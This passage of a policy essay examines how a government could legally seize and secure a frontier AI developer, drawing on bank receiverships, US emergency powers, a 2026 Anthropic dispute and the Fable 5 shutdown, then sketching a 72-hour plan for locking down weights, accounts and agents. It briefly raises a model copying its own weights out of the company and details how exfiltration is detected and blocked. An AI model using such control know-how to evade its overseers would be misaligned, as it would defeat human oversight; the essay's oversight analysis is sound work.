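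The deception left the FDIC almost none of its usual time to prepare. In March 1999, Keystone had reported a capital ratio of 16.5 percent, which on paper put it far above the level that starts the 90-day deadline. If that ratio applied to all its assets, the bank claimed about $180 million in capital. The $515 million in loans that had to be removed was almost three times that amount, so none of the capital was left.

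The regulator closed the bank on Wednesday, September 1, about a week after the discovery. That left little time to organize an auction, and a bidder would have had good reason to distrust every remaining loan file. The FDIC began sending depositors checks the following Tuesday, which suggests the deposit records were in better shape than the loan records. There was no buyer to protect customers with balances above the insurance limit, then $100,000. One couple lost $123,000 in retirement savings, according to a summary of local newspaper reports by the journalists' organization IRE (2025). The bank had claimed $1.1 billion in assets, and early estimates put the cost to the insurance fund at $750 million to $850 million.

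### When legal power is not enough

A custodian can make up for some kinds of poor preparation after it takes control. A lack of specialists is often the easiest to fix, though hiring them can be expensive. In 2023 the FDIC hired its first outside adviser within a day, but a new adviser still has to learn how the company works.

Unknown systems are harder to secure, because the people who understand them usually work for the company. If those people leave or refuse to help, outsiders have to map the systems on their own, and they cannot be sure they have closed every way in until they finish.

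Unreliable records can take even longer to sort out. Extra staff can check a ledger faster, but if it is false, they have to rebuild it from what customers, suppliers and other outsiders can prove, and some of those people may have reasons to lie.

An agency has to rehearse before a takeover. Rehearsing also lets it discover that it lacks a specialist or a list of systems while it still has time to fix the problem. A government that wanted to take over an AI developer would have no routine cases to learn from, so it would have to rely on exercises.

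## Whether the law would allow an AI developer to be seized as quickly

The US government also has no law written for taking over an AI developer. It would have to rely on powers designed for factories, foreign enemies, criminals and fraudsters. Some of these powers can be used within hours, but none lets officials replace a company's owners and managers with a prepared agency without first asking a judge, as the FDIC can when it closes a bank on a Friday evening.

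### What the bank rules have that AI law lacks

A bank needs a charter, and the agency that granted it can close the bank. An AI developer needs no federal license to train a model or sell access to it. In June 2026 an executive order on the most capable models rejected licensing and instead set up a voluntary 30-day process for giving the government early access, according to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*

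An AI developer has an ordinary corporate charter from a state. In Delaware, the legal home of many large US companies, the attorney general can ask a court to revoke a charter for abuse of corporate powers, and the court can appoint a receiver (title 8, section 284 of the state code). But the attorney general has to win the lawsuit first, which would probably take months.

The law also sets no trigger for seizing an AI developer. A regulator can calculate from a bank's accounts whether its equity has fallen to 2 percent of its assets, but experts can disagree about whether a model is dangerous, as they did in 2026 over Anthropic's Fable 5. The government directed that access be temporarily restricted because it believed it had learned of a way around the model's safeguards, while Anthropic said the problem was limited. The Cairo Review concluded that it was still unclear who had authority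 to restrict a model's release.

No agency is set up to act as receiver for an AI developer. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, evaluates models under voluntary agreements, but that is very different from running a company that develops them.

Courts generally cannot restrain the FDIC. In *Fahey*, the Supreme Court allowed seizure before a hearing, partly because of the history of banking. An AI developer could point out that its industry has no such history, and could ask a judge for an injunction the same day. Congress could limit the courts' role, but courts could usually still hear constitutional claims unless Congress clearly excluded them, according to a discussion of *Webster v. Doe* (1988) on Lawfare, a national security law website.

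### How far existing powers reach

The table compares the closest existing powers. The times are rough estimates and assume that officials have already prepared their case.

| Power | Judge's approval first? | Time to first effect | Who runs the company afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act order | No | Days, perhaps less in an emergency | The same managers |
| Plant seizure under 50 U.S.C. § 3816 | No | Days or weeks, once the company refuses an order | A government agency |
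| Emergency economic powers | No | Hours | The same managers, with frozen assets |
| Search and seizure warrant | Yes, usually in secret | Hours | The same managers |
| Court-appointed receiver | Yes, sometimes in secret | About a day | The receiver, under the court |

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War. It lets the president require a company to put government contracts ahead of other work. The president can also use it to control the distribution of materials, services and facilities needed for national defense. President Biden used it in 2023 to make AI developers report safety test results.

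The act could restrict AI development without a takeover. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) pointed out in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that the government might claim so much computing power for its own project that nobody else could train a leading model. She added that people disagree about whether this is feasible, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

A priority order under the Defense Production Act leaves a company's managers in place, and a supplier can generally reject an order for something it does not supply. If the government demanded a model without its safety restrictions, the developer could argue that no such product existed. The act originally also let the government requisition property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953. Most of the remaining powers will also expire unless Congress renews them.

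A section of the selective service law, which Congress wrote for factories in 1948, comes closer to a real takeover. If a company refuses certain compulsory orders for the armed forces, the president can take "immediate possession" of its plant and have a government agency run it. It is uncertain whether a court would treat a trained model as an "article" the government can order, or a rented data center as the developer's plant. The government may also run the plant only to produce what it needs, so the law fits a shortage of weapons better than a dangerous model.

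The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president declare an emergency over a threat that comes wholly or largely from abroad. The Treasury can then freeze, without warning, property in which a foreign country or person has an interest. The government can confiscate property under this law only during armed hostilities or after an attack, and only from foreign owners involved in the hostilities or attack.

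This might work against a developer that was secretly passing model weights to a foreign government. It would be much harder to justify against an American company with a few foreign investors. Freezing the company's money could also make matters worse, because the company would need Treasury permission to pay its engineers and its electricity bill.

A judge can approve a search warrant by phone and keep it sealed, and agents can then copy or remove computers. This is probably the quickest and quietest way to get physical possession of evidence. But a warrant does not let agents fire the chief executive. They also need probable cause to believe that what they take is connected to a crime, so a warrant is no use if the developer is doing something dangerous but legal.

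**A court-appointed receiver.** Judges sometimes put a receiver in charge of a company to protect its property during a lawsuit. In February 2009 a federal court in Dallas did this to the companies of Allen Stanford, a financier accused of a huge fraud, before they could respond. An emergency order issued without notice normally lasts at most 14 days, and a hearing follows. If a developer were stealing from its investors, the Securities and Exchange Commission could probably act this quickly, but it would have no obvious claim against an honest company with a dangerous model.

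### The steel seizure case

A president might claim that the Constitution allows an emergency seizure without a statute. The main obstacle is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court's 1952 decision on the steel industry.

On April 8, 1952, steelworkers were about to strike, and President Truman feared a steel shortage during the Korean War. He ordered Charles Sawyer, the secretary of commerce, to take over most of the country's mills. Sawyer took legal control that night by appointing the companies' own presidents to run the mills for the government. The takeover was easy because little changed inside the mills. A government that distrusted an AI developer's managers could not leave them in charge in the same way.

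The companies sued, and a district judge ruled against the government at the end of April. An appeals court let the government keep the mills while the case went to the Supreme Court. The justices ruled against Truman six to three on June 2, which was 55 days after the seizure.

Justice Hugo Black wrote for the Court that the president's power had to come from Congress or the Constitution. No statute authorized the seizure, and the power to command the armed forces did not include taking private property to keep factories running. In 1947, Congress had considered allowing seizures in labor disputes and rejected the idea. The government called the Defense Production Act's procedure "much too cumbersome" for the crisis.

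Later courts have relied most on a separate opinion by Justice Robert Jackson. He wrote that the president's power is strongest when Congress has authorized an action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the action conflicts with what Congress wants. A developer's lawyers would argue that a seizure today falls in the last category, because Congress let the power to requisition property expire and attached narrow conditions to the powers it kept. The government could reply that Congress has never considered this kind of danger. It could also cite Justice Tom Clark, who voted against Truman but accepted that a president has broad power in a grave emergency when Congress has not set a procedure.

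*Youngstown* therefore makes a seizure without a statute risky, but a court might not stop one in time. The government held the mills for almost eight weeks and then gave them back. If it held an AI developer for that long, it could copy the model weights, and a judge could not easily undo the copying.

### What happened between the government and Anthropic

In 2026, during a public dispute with Anthropic, the Department of War (the government's current name for the Department of Defense) threatened to force the company to provide its services, but never tried to take it over. The dispute is the best recent evidence of how quickly officials, a leading developer and the courts act under pressure.

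The Department of War wanted to use Anthropic's model Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. Most of the dates below come from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

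| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| February 24 | Secretary Pete Hegseth gives Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday to agree |
| February 27 | President Trump tells federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth tells military contractors to stop doing business with it |
| March 3 | Hegseth formally designates Anthropic a "supply chain risk" |
| March 9 | Anthropic sues in California and Washington, D.C. |
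| March 26 | The California court blocks the government's actions |
| April 8 | The appeals court in Washington refuses to pause a parallel designation under another law |
| August 27 | The California court rules for Anthropic on most of its claims |
| September 25 | The appeals court rules for the government |
| October 13 | Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case |

At the February meeting, Hegseth said he would label Anthropic a security risk if it refused, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to declare it essential to national security and compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. He never used the Act. The government did apply the risk label, which it had never before applied to an American company, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026).

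Almost everything happened in public. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published his refusal on Thursday. Trump posted his order on social media at 3:47 p.m. on Friday, more than an hour before the deadline, and Hegseth followed a little over an hour later. If the government had been planning a seizure, Anthropic would have had three days to hide or move anything it wanted to protect.

Some agencies blocked access to Claude that same day. But the government was acting as a customer, and a customer can stop using a product without knowing how the supplier works. Even so, the Department of War gave itself six months to replace Claude in its systems.

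The department also made its announcements before putting any risk analysis in writing. Its only written analysis was a four-page memo dated March 2, three days later, which warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation. The California court found that Anthropic could not access or shut down a model after delivering it to the department, and the government offered no evidence to the contrary. A short meeting with the company's engineers could have cleared this up. On March 4 the official who wrote the memo was still negotiating with Amodei, and told him "we are very close here."

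### Why two courts disagreed

Judge Rita Lin, in California, found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticizing it and had violated the company's right to notice and a chance to respond. She accepted that the government can sometimes act before giving notice, for example to freeze a suspected terrorist group's money before the group can move it. But she found no such urgency in a dispute over a supplier, particularly since the department controlled when it would install any new model.

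A threat to model weights could be much more urgent, because someone warned of a seizure might send a copy abroad before the hearing. The case Lin cited, *Al Haramain Islamic Foundation v. Treasury* (2012), supports a surprise freeze on these grounds. But the appeals court also held that the Treasury should have obtained a warrant before freezing the property of an organization based in the United States. A cautious government might therefore secure the computers with a sealed warrant, which would require evidence of a crime, then hold a prompt hearing about anything more permanent.

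The Washington court was reviewing the designation under a different law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. In April it weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military purchasing during a conflict. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reported that the court refused to pause the designation, although it accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported that a government lawyer said at the May hearing that the department had chosen the label over a milder measure because it had to act quickly.

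In September the court upheld the designation by two to one. The majority said that a supply chain risk could arise from "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it," according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress meant the law for deliberate, deceptive sabotage. CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, warned that the ruling could turn the law into a tool for pressuring suppliers.

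The case was still open in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the full court to rehear the case, because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that favored the executive.

Even if the September ruling stands, it gives only limited support to a seizure. The government has wide freedom to choose its suppliers, and Anthropic kept its property, its managers and most of its customers. Seizing the whole company would interfere with far stronger rights. The California court blocked the government's actions 17 days after the lawsuit was filed, and a judge would probably act faster if federal agents were already in the company's offices.

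### What the government would owe the owners

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use. Anthropic's shareholders, unlike those of an insolvent bank, had a lot to lose when its stock began trading in November 2026. The company was worth about $1.75 trillion at the end of the first day, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). That is roughly a quarter of annual federal spending.

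Compensation normally means the market price, which is easier to determine for a company with publicly traded shares. The government does not have to pay before it takes the property, as long as the owners can sue for the money later. The model weights would probably count as property too, because the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property. If the government copied the weights and then returned the company, it could still owe compensation for the copy.

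A temporary takeover would cost less, but it could still be expensive. In *United States v. Pewee Coal* (1951), the Court required the government to pay for losses it had caused while running a coal mine during the Second World War. If a custodian ran a developer worth $1 trillion for three months, and a fair return for the owners was 8 percent a year, the government would owe $20 billion for the use of the company, about as much as the FDIC first expected to lose on Silicon Valley Bank. If customers and engineers left and the company lost 15 percent of its value, the owners would demand another $150 billion.

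The government might owe much less if it were preventing a disaster rather than using the company for its own purposes. Later in 1952, the Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Caltex* that the government owed nothing for oil facilities the Army had destroyed in Manila to keep them from Japanese forces. Officials could make a similar argument for deleting a model that thieves were about to steal, but the argument would be much weaker if the government kept the model and used it.

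In *Youngstown*, the Court noted doubts about whether owners could recover damages when officials took their property without legal authority. Those doubts give judges more reason to order the property returned immediately, so a clear statute would protect the government as well as the owners.

The FDIC recovers its losses by charging thousands of banks, but an insurance fund paid for by a handful of AI developers could not cover the purchase of one of them. A practical law would therefore aim to keep any period of control short and return the company whenever possible.

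### What a seizure law would need

Congress has given agencies powers like the FDIC's over companies that aren't banks. On July 30, 2008, it created a new regulator for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two giant mortgage companies, with the power to appoint itself conservator. The regulator took over both companies 38 days later, on Saturday, September 6. It could move so fast partly because it inherited staff from an agency that had supervised the companies for years.

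The 2010 Dodd-Frank Act shows how Congress could require a judge's approval without giving much warning. It allows the FDIC to become receiver of a large financial company that is not an insured bank. If the company's board objects, the Treasury secretary secretly asks a federal court to authorize the receivership. If the judge doesn't rule within 24 hours, the receivership begins automatically. Anyone who recklessly leaks the request can go to prison (12 U.S.C. § 5382). The government has never used this procedure, so nobody knows how well it would work. A day may be too long if someone is already copying the weights, so a law for AI developers would need an immediate order to preserve the computers and data.

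Such a law would have to supply at least five things:

- **A trigger.** It should depend on events that outsiders can check, such as a confirmed theft of model weights, a model operating beyond its developer's control, or managers hiding test results from inspectors. "Dangerous AI" would be too vague.
- **A standing agency.** It would need permanent staff who understand the technology. Developers will rarely fail, so the staff would need regular inspection work to keep their skills.
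- **Advance access.** Inspectors would have to know the main computers, contracts and employees before an emergency.
- **Rehearsals.** The agency would need to practice with developers and the companies that run their data centers, including exercises in which some managers refuse to help.
- **Wind-down plans.** Each developer would explain how a custodian could stop its riskier work, keep important customers running, pay staff and suppliers, and return or sell the business.

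The plans would have to distinguish training models from running them. A hospital may depend on an existing model to process its records even if the developer must stop training the next one. A custodian who turned everything off could harm customers who had nothing to do with the emergency.

A wind-down plan would also be useful to a thief, because it would show where the valuable files were and who controlled them. The agency would have to protect the plan at least as carefully as the developer protects its weights.

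### What current proposals would provide

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain warning signs, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026). The new department could become the standing agency, and the list of warning signs might help define a trigger for a takeover. But the reported provisions do not include a receiver, rehearsals or wind-down plans, so it is unclear who would take control if a developer ignored the ban.

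The White House accord of September 29, 2026, is voluntary, so it cannot give the government the right to take over a company that breaks it. Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The auditors could learn some of what a custodian would need to know.

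The Cairo Review also mentions a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn that refers to "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for superintelligent AI. The Review interprets this as an early sign of contingency planning rather than an immediate policy.

Hastings-Woodhouse offers more practical detail, but for a project the government already controls. She proposes clear limits at which work must stop, a technical board with legal authority from Congress, and reporting rules that apply well before a model reaches the danger level. She also suggests an emergency warning channel modeled on a US intelligence system that, in its first year, cut the time to alert the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. A seizure law could borrow all of these measures, but it would still need rules for entering a private company and giving it back.

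None of these measures would supply all five parts. In an emergency now, the government would have to assemble a team and find a legal basis at the same time.

### The case against a seizure power

The Anthropic dispute shows how a president could abuse such a power. Lin concluded that officials had wanted to make an example of a critic, while the appeals court accepted the department's judgment on national security. Courts disagreed this sharply over a supply contract, so owners have good reason to fear a law that lets officials take the whole company. The threat of seizure alone could be enough to make a developer remove a safety restriction or stop criticizing the government.

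Congress could reduce this danger by excluding disputes over contracts and speech as grounds for seizure, requiring a judge's approval within a day, and requiring the company's return after 30 days unless a court extended the seizure. It could also forbid the custodian to use the models for anything except keeping existing services running. These limits would help, but a judge with 24 hours has to rely heavily on what the government says. Regular inspection reports, written before any dispute, would be much better evidence than a memo written after the government had decided to seize the company.

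Another objection is that rivals would continue. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, a former engineer at a leading lab, imagines the government gradually forcing its way into Anthropic. Key researchers leave, investors lose confidence, and the government ends up controlling a company that has fallen behind. As a real example of how hard it is to buy a leading position, jhallard cites Meta, which hired top researchers with pay packages worth tens of millions of dollars but had still not caught up with the best US labs when the essay appeared in early 2026.

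How much other developers' progress matters depends on the reason for the takeover. If the custodian needs to stop thieves from copying one developer's weights, progress elsewhere doesn't defeat the purpose. If the government wants to slow down AI in general, it would need rules for every US developer and probably an agreement with other countries, because seizing one company would mostly help its competitors, including those in China.

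Critics can also argue that the government has milder options. The Cairo Review considers a gradual increase in control more likely than a sudden takeover, starting with reporting and testing, then conditions on some releases, then closer military involvement. The restriction on Fable 5 suggests that officials can sometimes limit access to a model without taking over its developer.

These measures are usually better when the managers are willing and able to comply. They are of little use if the managers are hiding the problem or have lost control of their systems, which is when a seizure power would be most valuable. But the threat of a takeover could also lead a company to keep a copy of its weights in another country, where a US custodian would need a foreign government's help to reach it.

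## Securing an AI developer's models, computers and accounts

Suppose Congress has settled the legal questions, and a custodian arrives at an AI developer at 5 p.m. on a Friday with a valid order. Within 72 hours, the custodian's staff need to be the ones deciding who can copy a model, start a training run or change a password. No government has tried this at a leading developer. The closest case came on the evening of Friday, June 12, 2026, when the US government made Anthropic withdraw its newest models.

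### How Anthropic switched off Fable 5

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12, Anthropic received an export control order that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order applied even to foreign nationals on Anthropic's staff. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public three days earlier. Mythos 5, which used the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, was available only to selected partners.

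The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). A custodian could accidentally cause the same problem, so its instructions should use categories that the developer's systems record, such as model, account or region.

Willison (2026), a programmer, ran a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. The model responded at 9:57 p.m. but was unavailable at 9:59, 4 hours and 38 minutes after the order arrived. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a source familiar with Anthropic who said that officials had allowed 90 minutes. If that period began when the order arrived, the shutdown took about three times as long.

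Customers could also reach the models through cloud companies, which rent out computers and software over the internet, so Anthropic could not cut off all access by itself. Amazon told its customers that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions, according to a copy of the notice in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). Microsoft's AI service and the programming tool GitHub Copilot also lost Fable 5, according to The State of AI's *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5* (2026).

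This is good evidence that a cooperative developer can end public access to a model in one evening, but much weaker evidence about a takeover, because the government only sent a letter and Anthropic's own staff did the work. The weights stayed where they were, and the company's other models kept running.

The government lifted the controls 18 days after the shutdown, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic restored its own services the next day and said the cloud companies would follow as quickly as possible. Most of the delay therefore came from negotiating with the government and building a better safeguard. The technical restart was fairly quick, partly because the same engineers were still there.

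### What the custodian has to secure

The closing team at a failed bank can lock the vault and count the cash, but a custodian at Anthropic would find that other companies own most of the machines. According to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026), Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but by June 30 it had signed about $321.4 billion in leases that had not yet started.

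Anthropic gets its computing power from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). It has also begun leasing dedicated data centers that partners run, the first of which opened in 2026.

A custodian would have to secure at least the following:

| Asset | Who can act | Cooperation needed | How the custodian would know it was done |
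|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of the weights | Storage and security engineers | A list of every place that stores or runs a model | The files match the list, and the logs show no unexplained copying |
| Training runs | Engineers who schedule the computers' work | Someone who can tell training from other work | The schedule, the cloud bills and the power use all show a stop |
| Code and research data | Administrators of the code and file systems | A list of backups and of outside firms with access | Old accounts can no longer open the files |
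| Administrator accounts | The few people with the highest level of access | Their passwords and security keys, or a reset by the supplier | Old logins fail, and the custodian has approved every remaining administrator |
| Rented computers | Each cloud company | Acceptance of the custodian as the new customer | Written confirmation and a test from the custodian's own account |
| Data centers in the US | Site operators and landlords | Entry, guards and a plan of the network | An engineer has checked each outside connection |
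| Data centers abroad | Local operators, or cloud companies working remotely | Possibly the host country's government | Remote access fails, and someone local has inspected the site |
| AI agents already at work | The developer's engineers and its customers | Customers must cancel passwords they gave the agents | The agents have stopped, and their old passwords fail |

If the developer rents its computers, the cloud company can block the developer's account in a distant data center from the cloud company's own offices, so nobody has to reach every building on the first night. Amazon's notice about "all regions" suggests that this works across borders. Taking possession of a foreign machine is much harder, because a US order gives nobody the right to enter a building in another country.

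The suppliers also have their own interests. Amazon, Google and Microsoft invest in Anthropic, buy its models and sell competing ones, according to Forlini. Amazon and at least five other companies contacted officials in the hours before the Fable 5 shutdown, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Amazon may have had good reasons to report a security flaw, but a custodian should still limit what a competing supplier can see or copy while it helps.

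Listing every copy of a model's weights is difficult because a popular model runs in many places at once. Suppose 40 groups of computers each hold a copy, and the developer also keeps five backups and 20 checkpoints, which are versions saved during training, for a total of 65 files. The custodian can compute a digital fingerprint, a short code derived from a file's contents, to confirm that each file matches its entry on the list, but this can't rule out copies that aren't on the list.

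The custodian should also count models rather than product names. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were built on the same model, so anyone who obtained it would have had the basis of both.

In practice, the custodian would secure administrator accounts first, because someone with the highest level of access can create new accounts faster than the custodian can close old ones. If the current administrators refuse to help, the cloud company may be able to transfer ownership of the account. Many other accounts are for programs rather than people, and closing the wrong one can stop a service the custodian wanted to keep.

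An AI agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, such as fixing a program or processing invoices. It often uses passwords or digital keys to get into other systems. Switching off the model stops the agent, but the keys still work for anyone else who has them. A program that the agent started on another company's computer may also keep running. The developer can cancel the keys it issued, but only the customer can cancel the rest.

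Stopping agents abruptly can leave work half finished. If an agent is moving 100,000 patient records to a new database and stops after 60,000, the hospital has to find out which records are where. It is usually safer to let agents finish their current step but not start another, unless the agents' own behavior is the emergency.

**Checking the work.** Willison's script showed that one route to Fable 5 had closed, but such a test cannot detect a model running inside the company with no connection to the public. To check for one, the custodian needs evidence from outsiders, such as suppliers' bills and electricity meter readings, just as Keystone's examiners needed to hear from the companies that had bought its loans. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends research on controls built into AI chips, mainly for verifying international agreements. A custodian could use the same technology, which could eventually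 make these checks more reliable.

### Copying a model can take less than three minutes

The time to copy a file is its size in bits divided by the network speed in bits per second. A 2-terabyte file, an illustrative size for a large model, contains 16 trillion bits. Copying it takes 160 seconds at 100 gigabits (100 billion bits) per second, or about 4.4 hours at 1 gigabit per second.

Three minutes would be long enough to copy this file over the faster connection. In the first three minutes of the Bank of Clark County closing, the news only got from the chief executive's office to the FDIC's on-site manager.

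A custodian would probably take longer because it would have to serve the order, reach someone who can change the network, and get confirmation from several cloud companies. The table shows an assumed 30 minutes for these steps if everyone is ready, alongside the 4 hours and 38 minutes that the Fable 5 shutdown took.

| Network speed | Time for one copy | Copied in 30 minutes | Copied in 4 hours 38 minutes |
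|---|---|---|---|
| 100 gigabits per second | 160 seconds | 11 copies | 104 copies |
| 10 gigabits per second | 27 minutes | 1 copy | 10 copies |
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 11% of the file | 1 copy |
| 0.1 gigabits per second | 44 hours | 1% of the file | 10% of the file |

Real transfers are often slower, because other traffic uses the same connection and the disks may not keep up. But the fastest transfers in the table take so little time that the custodian cannot rely on arriving quickly enough to stop them. It needs the network operators to block large outgoing transfers at the moment the chief executive learns of the order, or preferably just before.

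As the last row shows, if the developer has limited how fast data can leave the machines that store the weights before a takeover, the custodian has most of a weekend to secure them. An inspector could check for this limit during a routine inspection, and it would also protect the developer from thieves.

A bank's receiver has a much easier problem, because a deposit is an entry in the bank's books, and the FDIC can correct that entry months later. Money that has left the bank may be hard to recover, but the ledger shows that it is gone.

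Copying a model's file leaves the original unchanged, and the copy works just as well without any connection to the developer. A court can order someone to delete the copy, but nobody can be sure that they deleted every version. The custodian may learn from network logs that a copy exists, which helps an investigation, but the custodian still cannot regain sole control of the model.

A copied model loses some of its commercial value as newer models come out. jhallard estimates that a model the government obtained would fall behind the best commercial ones within a quarter. Running the copy for many users also takes expensive computers. Neither limit helps much if the danger is what one group could do with the copy, because a model that can help design a weapon can still do so after a better model comes out.

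### Stopping training, stopping all use, or keeping services running

The custodian's first decision is what it wants to achieve, because each aim needs different controls.

**Stopping training** affects the fewest people. Engineers can set the run to end after the next checkpoint. If the system saves one every hour, the developer loses at most an hour of work, and customers who use existing models notice nothing.

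Finding all the training is the difficult part, because the same chips can train a model in the morning and answer customers' questions in the afternoon. According to Forlini, Anthropic uses its own software to schedule work across four kinds of chip at several suppliers. The custodian needs an engineer who understands that schedule so that it can compare the schedule with each supplier's records.

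**Stopping all use** means closing every route to every model: the website, the connections that other companies' software uses, the cloud companies' services, the agents and the developer's internal tools. Internal use is easy to overlook because customers don't see it, but it may matter most. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that a sufficiently powerful model might copy its own weights off the company's computers, even before training is complete. In that emergency, a custodian that closed only the public website would leave the dangerous model running inside the company.

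**Keeping services running under new control** is by far the hardest task. The custodian has to replace the people with final authority while the systems go on answering requests. It also has to keep engineers on call, keep safety filters working, and pay suppliers. Anthropic's prospectus described the software that divides up its computing work as the product of "years of significant investment." Outsiders could not learn to run it in a weekend, so the custodian would depend on the existing engineers.

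Stopping a service is quicker than keeping it running, because the custodian needs only one effective block on each route, while a running service needs every necessary part to work at once. Suppose the developer's programs use 2,000 passwords and digital keys, and the custodian replaces them all over the weekend. If each replacement has a 1 percent chance of breaking something, the custodian should expect about 20 failures. A custodian that only wants to stop the service can cancel all 2,000 and accept the failures.

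Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion for computing capacity over the coming years, even if it stops using that capacity, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). The payments fall due as the suppliers deliver the capacity.

Forlini reported that the company spent $5.6 billion on computing and took in $11.6 billion in revenue in the second quarter of 2026. At those rates, a complete three-day shutdown would lose the company about $380 million in revenue, and it would still owe about $185 million for computing, minus any charges that depend on use. A government could afford to cover that, but the larger loss would come from customers who left and did not return.

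A custodian that kept an AI developer's services running for months would also risk having suppliers cancel their contracts. According to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), either SpaceX or Anthropic can end their two computing agreements on 90 days' notice, starting in January 2027 for one and March for the other. The FDIC can stop a bank's suppliers from canceling for 90 days. Unless a new law gave the custodian a similar power, the developer could lose part of its computing capacity within about three months of the takeover.

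In most emergencies, the custodian should probably first stop training, block any copying of the weights, and leave existing services to the people who already run them. This gives the custodian time to make a better decision. If the deployed model is itself the danger, the custodian has to stop all use of it and accept the harm to customers.

### The first 72 hours

An AI service doesn't close on Friday evening as a bank does. At 5 p.m. on a Friday in June in New York, it is already 6 a.m. on Saturday in Tokyo, and agents may be in the middle of tasks that began hours earlier. The custodian has to take control of the service while people are using it, or turn it off.

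Nobody has rehearsed the schedule below in public, so the times are guesses.

In the first hour, the custodian serves the order on the chief executive, the network team and every cloud company at the same time. The network team blocks large outgoing transfers. The cloud companies stop anyone from creating administrator accounts, deleting files or erasing logs. The machines stay on, because switching them off could destroy evidence in their memory and needlessly interrupt customers.

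On Friday night, the custodian takes over the highest-level administrator accounts and requires two of its own people to approve any movement of the weights. Training stops at the next checkpoint. The engineers who run the public service keep working, but they can no longer decide who has access.

On Saturday, the team compares the developer's inventory with its suppliers' records. If the bills cover 50,000 chips and the developer's list accounts for only 46,000, someone has to find out what the other 4,000 are used for. They may be spares. Other staff visit the main data centers and ask large customers to review the passwords they have given to agents.

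On Sunday, the team replaces the remaining passwords in small groups and checks after each group that the service still works. It also tries to restart one service from a backup. Until this works, the team cannot be sure of recovering from an accident or sabotage.

By 5 p.m. on Monday, the custodian should be able to list who has access to each known copy of the weights, which training runs it has stopped, and which sites it has not yet verified. Some sites will probably still be unverified, and the custodian should report them rather than claim complete control without having checked.

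The first hour matters more than the rest of the weekend combined, because a copy of a model taken on Friday cannot be recovered, while a password mistake on Sunday might interrupt a service for an afternoon.

### What customers lose when a service stops

Anthropic said that the Fable 5 order recalled a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people." According to Nolan, the British MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using the model. The law firm Mishcon de Reya pointed out in *Who pulls the plug* that customers outside the United States had lost it with a few hours' notice and no transition period.

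The damage could have been much worse. Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so probably few organizations depended on it completely. Anthropic's older models still worked, and the error message Willison received suggested one of them. According to The State of AI, existing sessions began to fail, while new requests went to an older model.

If a custodian stopped every model that a leading developer offers, customers would have to switch to another company. Large customers may already have contracts with two developers, but many smaller ones would have to rewrite and test their software first. The other developers might also lack the computing capacity to serve them. Anthropic's prospectus described customer demand as consistently greater than its capacity, according to Global Data Center Hub. If its competitors have a similar shortage, they could not quickly take on tens of millions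 of new users.

The custodian can reduce the harm by closing services in stages. It might first stop new sign-ups and shut down the most capable models, then give hospitals and emergency services a few days on an older model. The wind-down plan should list the critical customers, because identifying them on Friday night would take too long.

### What happens when a very large load leaves the grid

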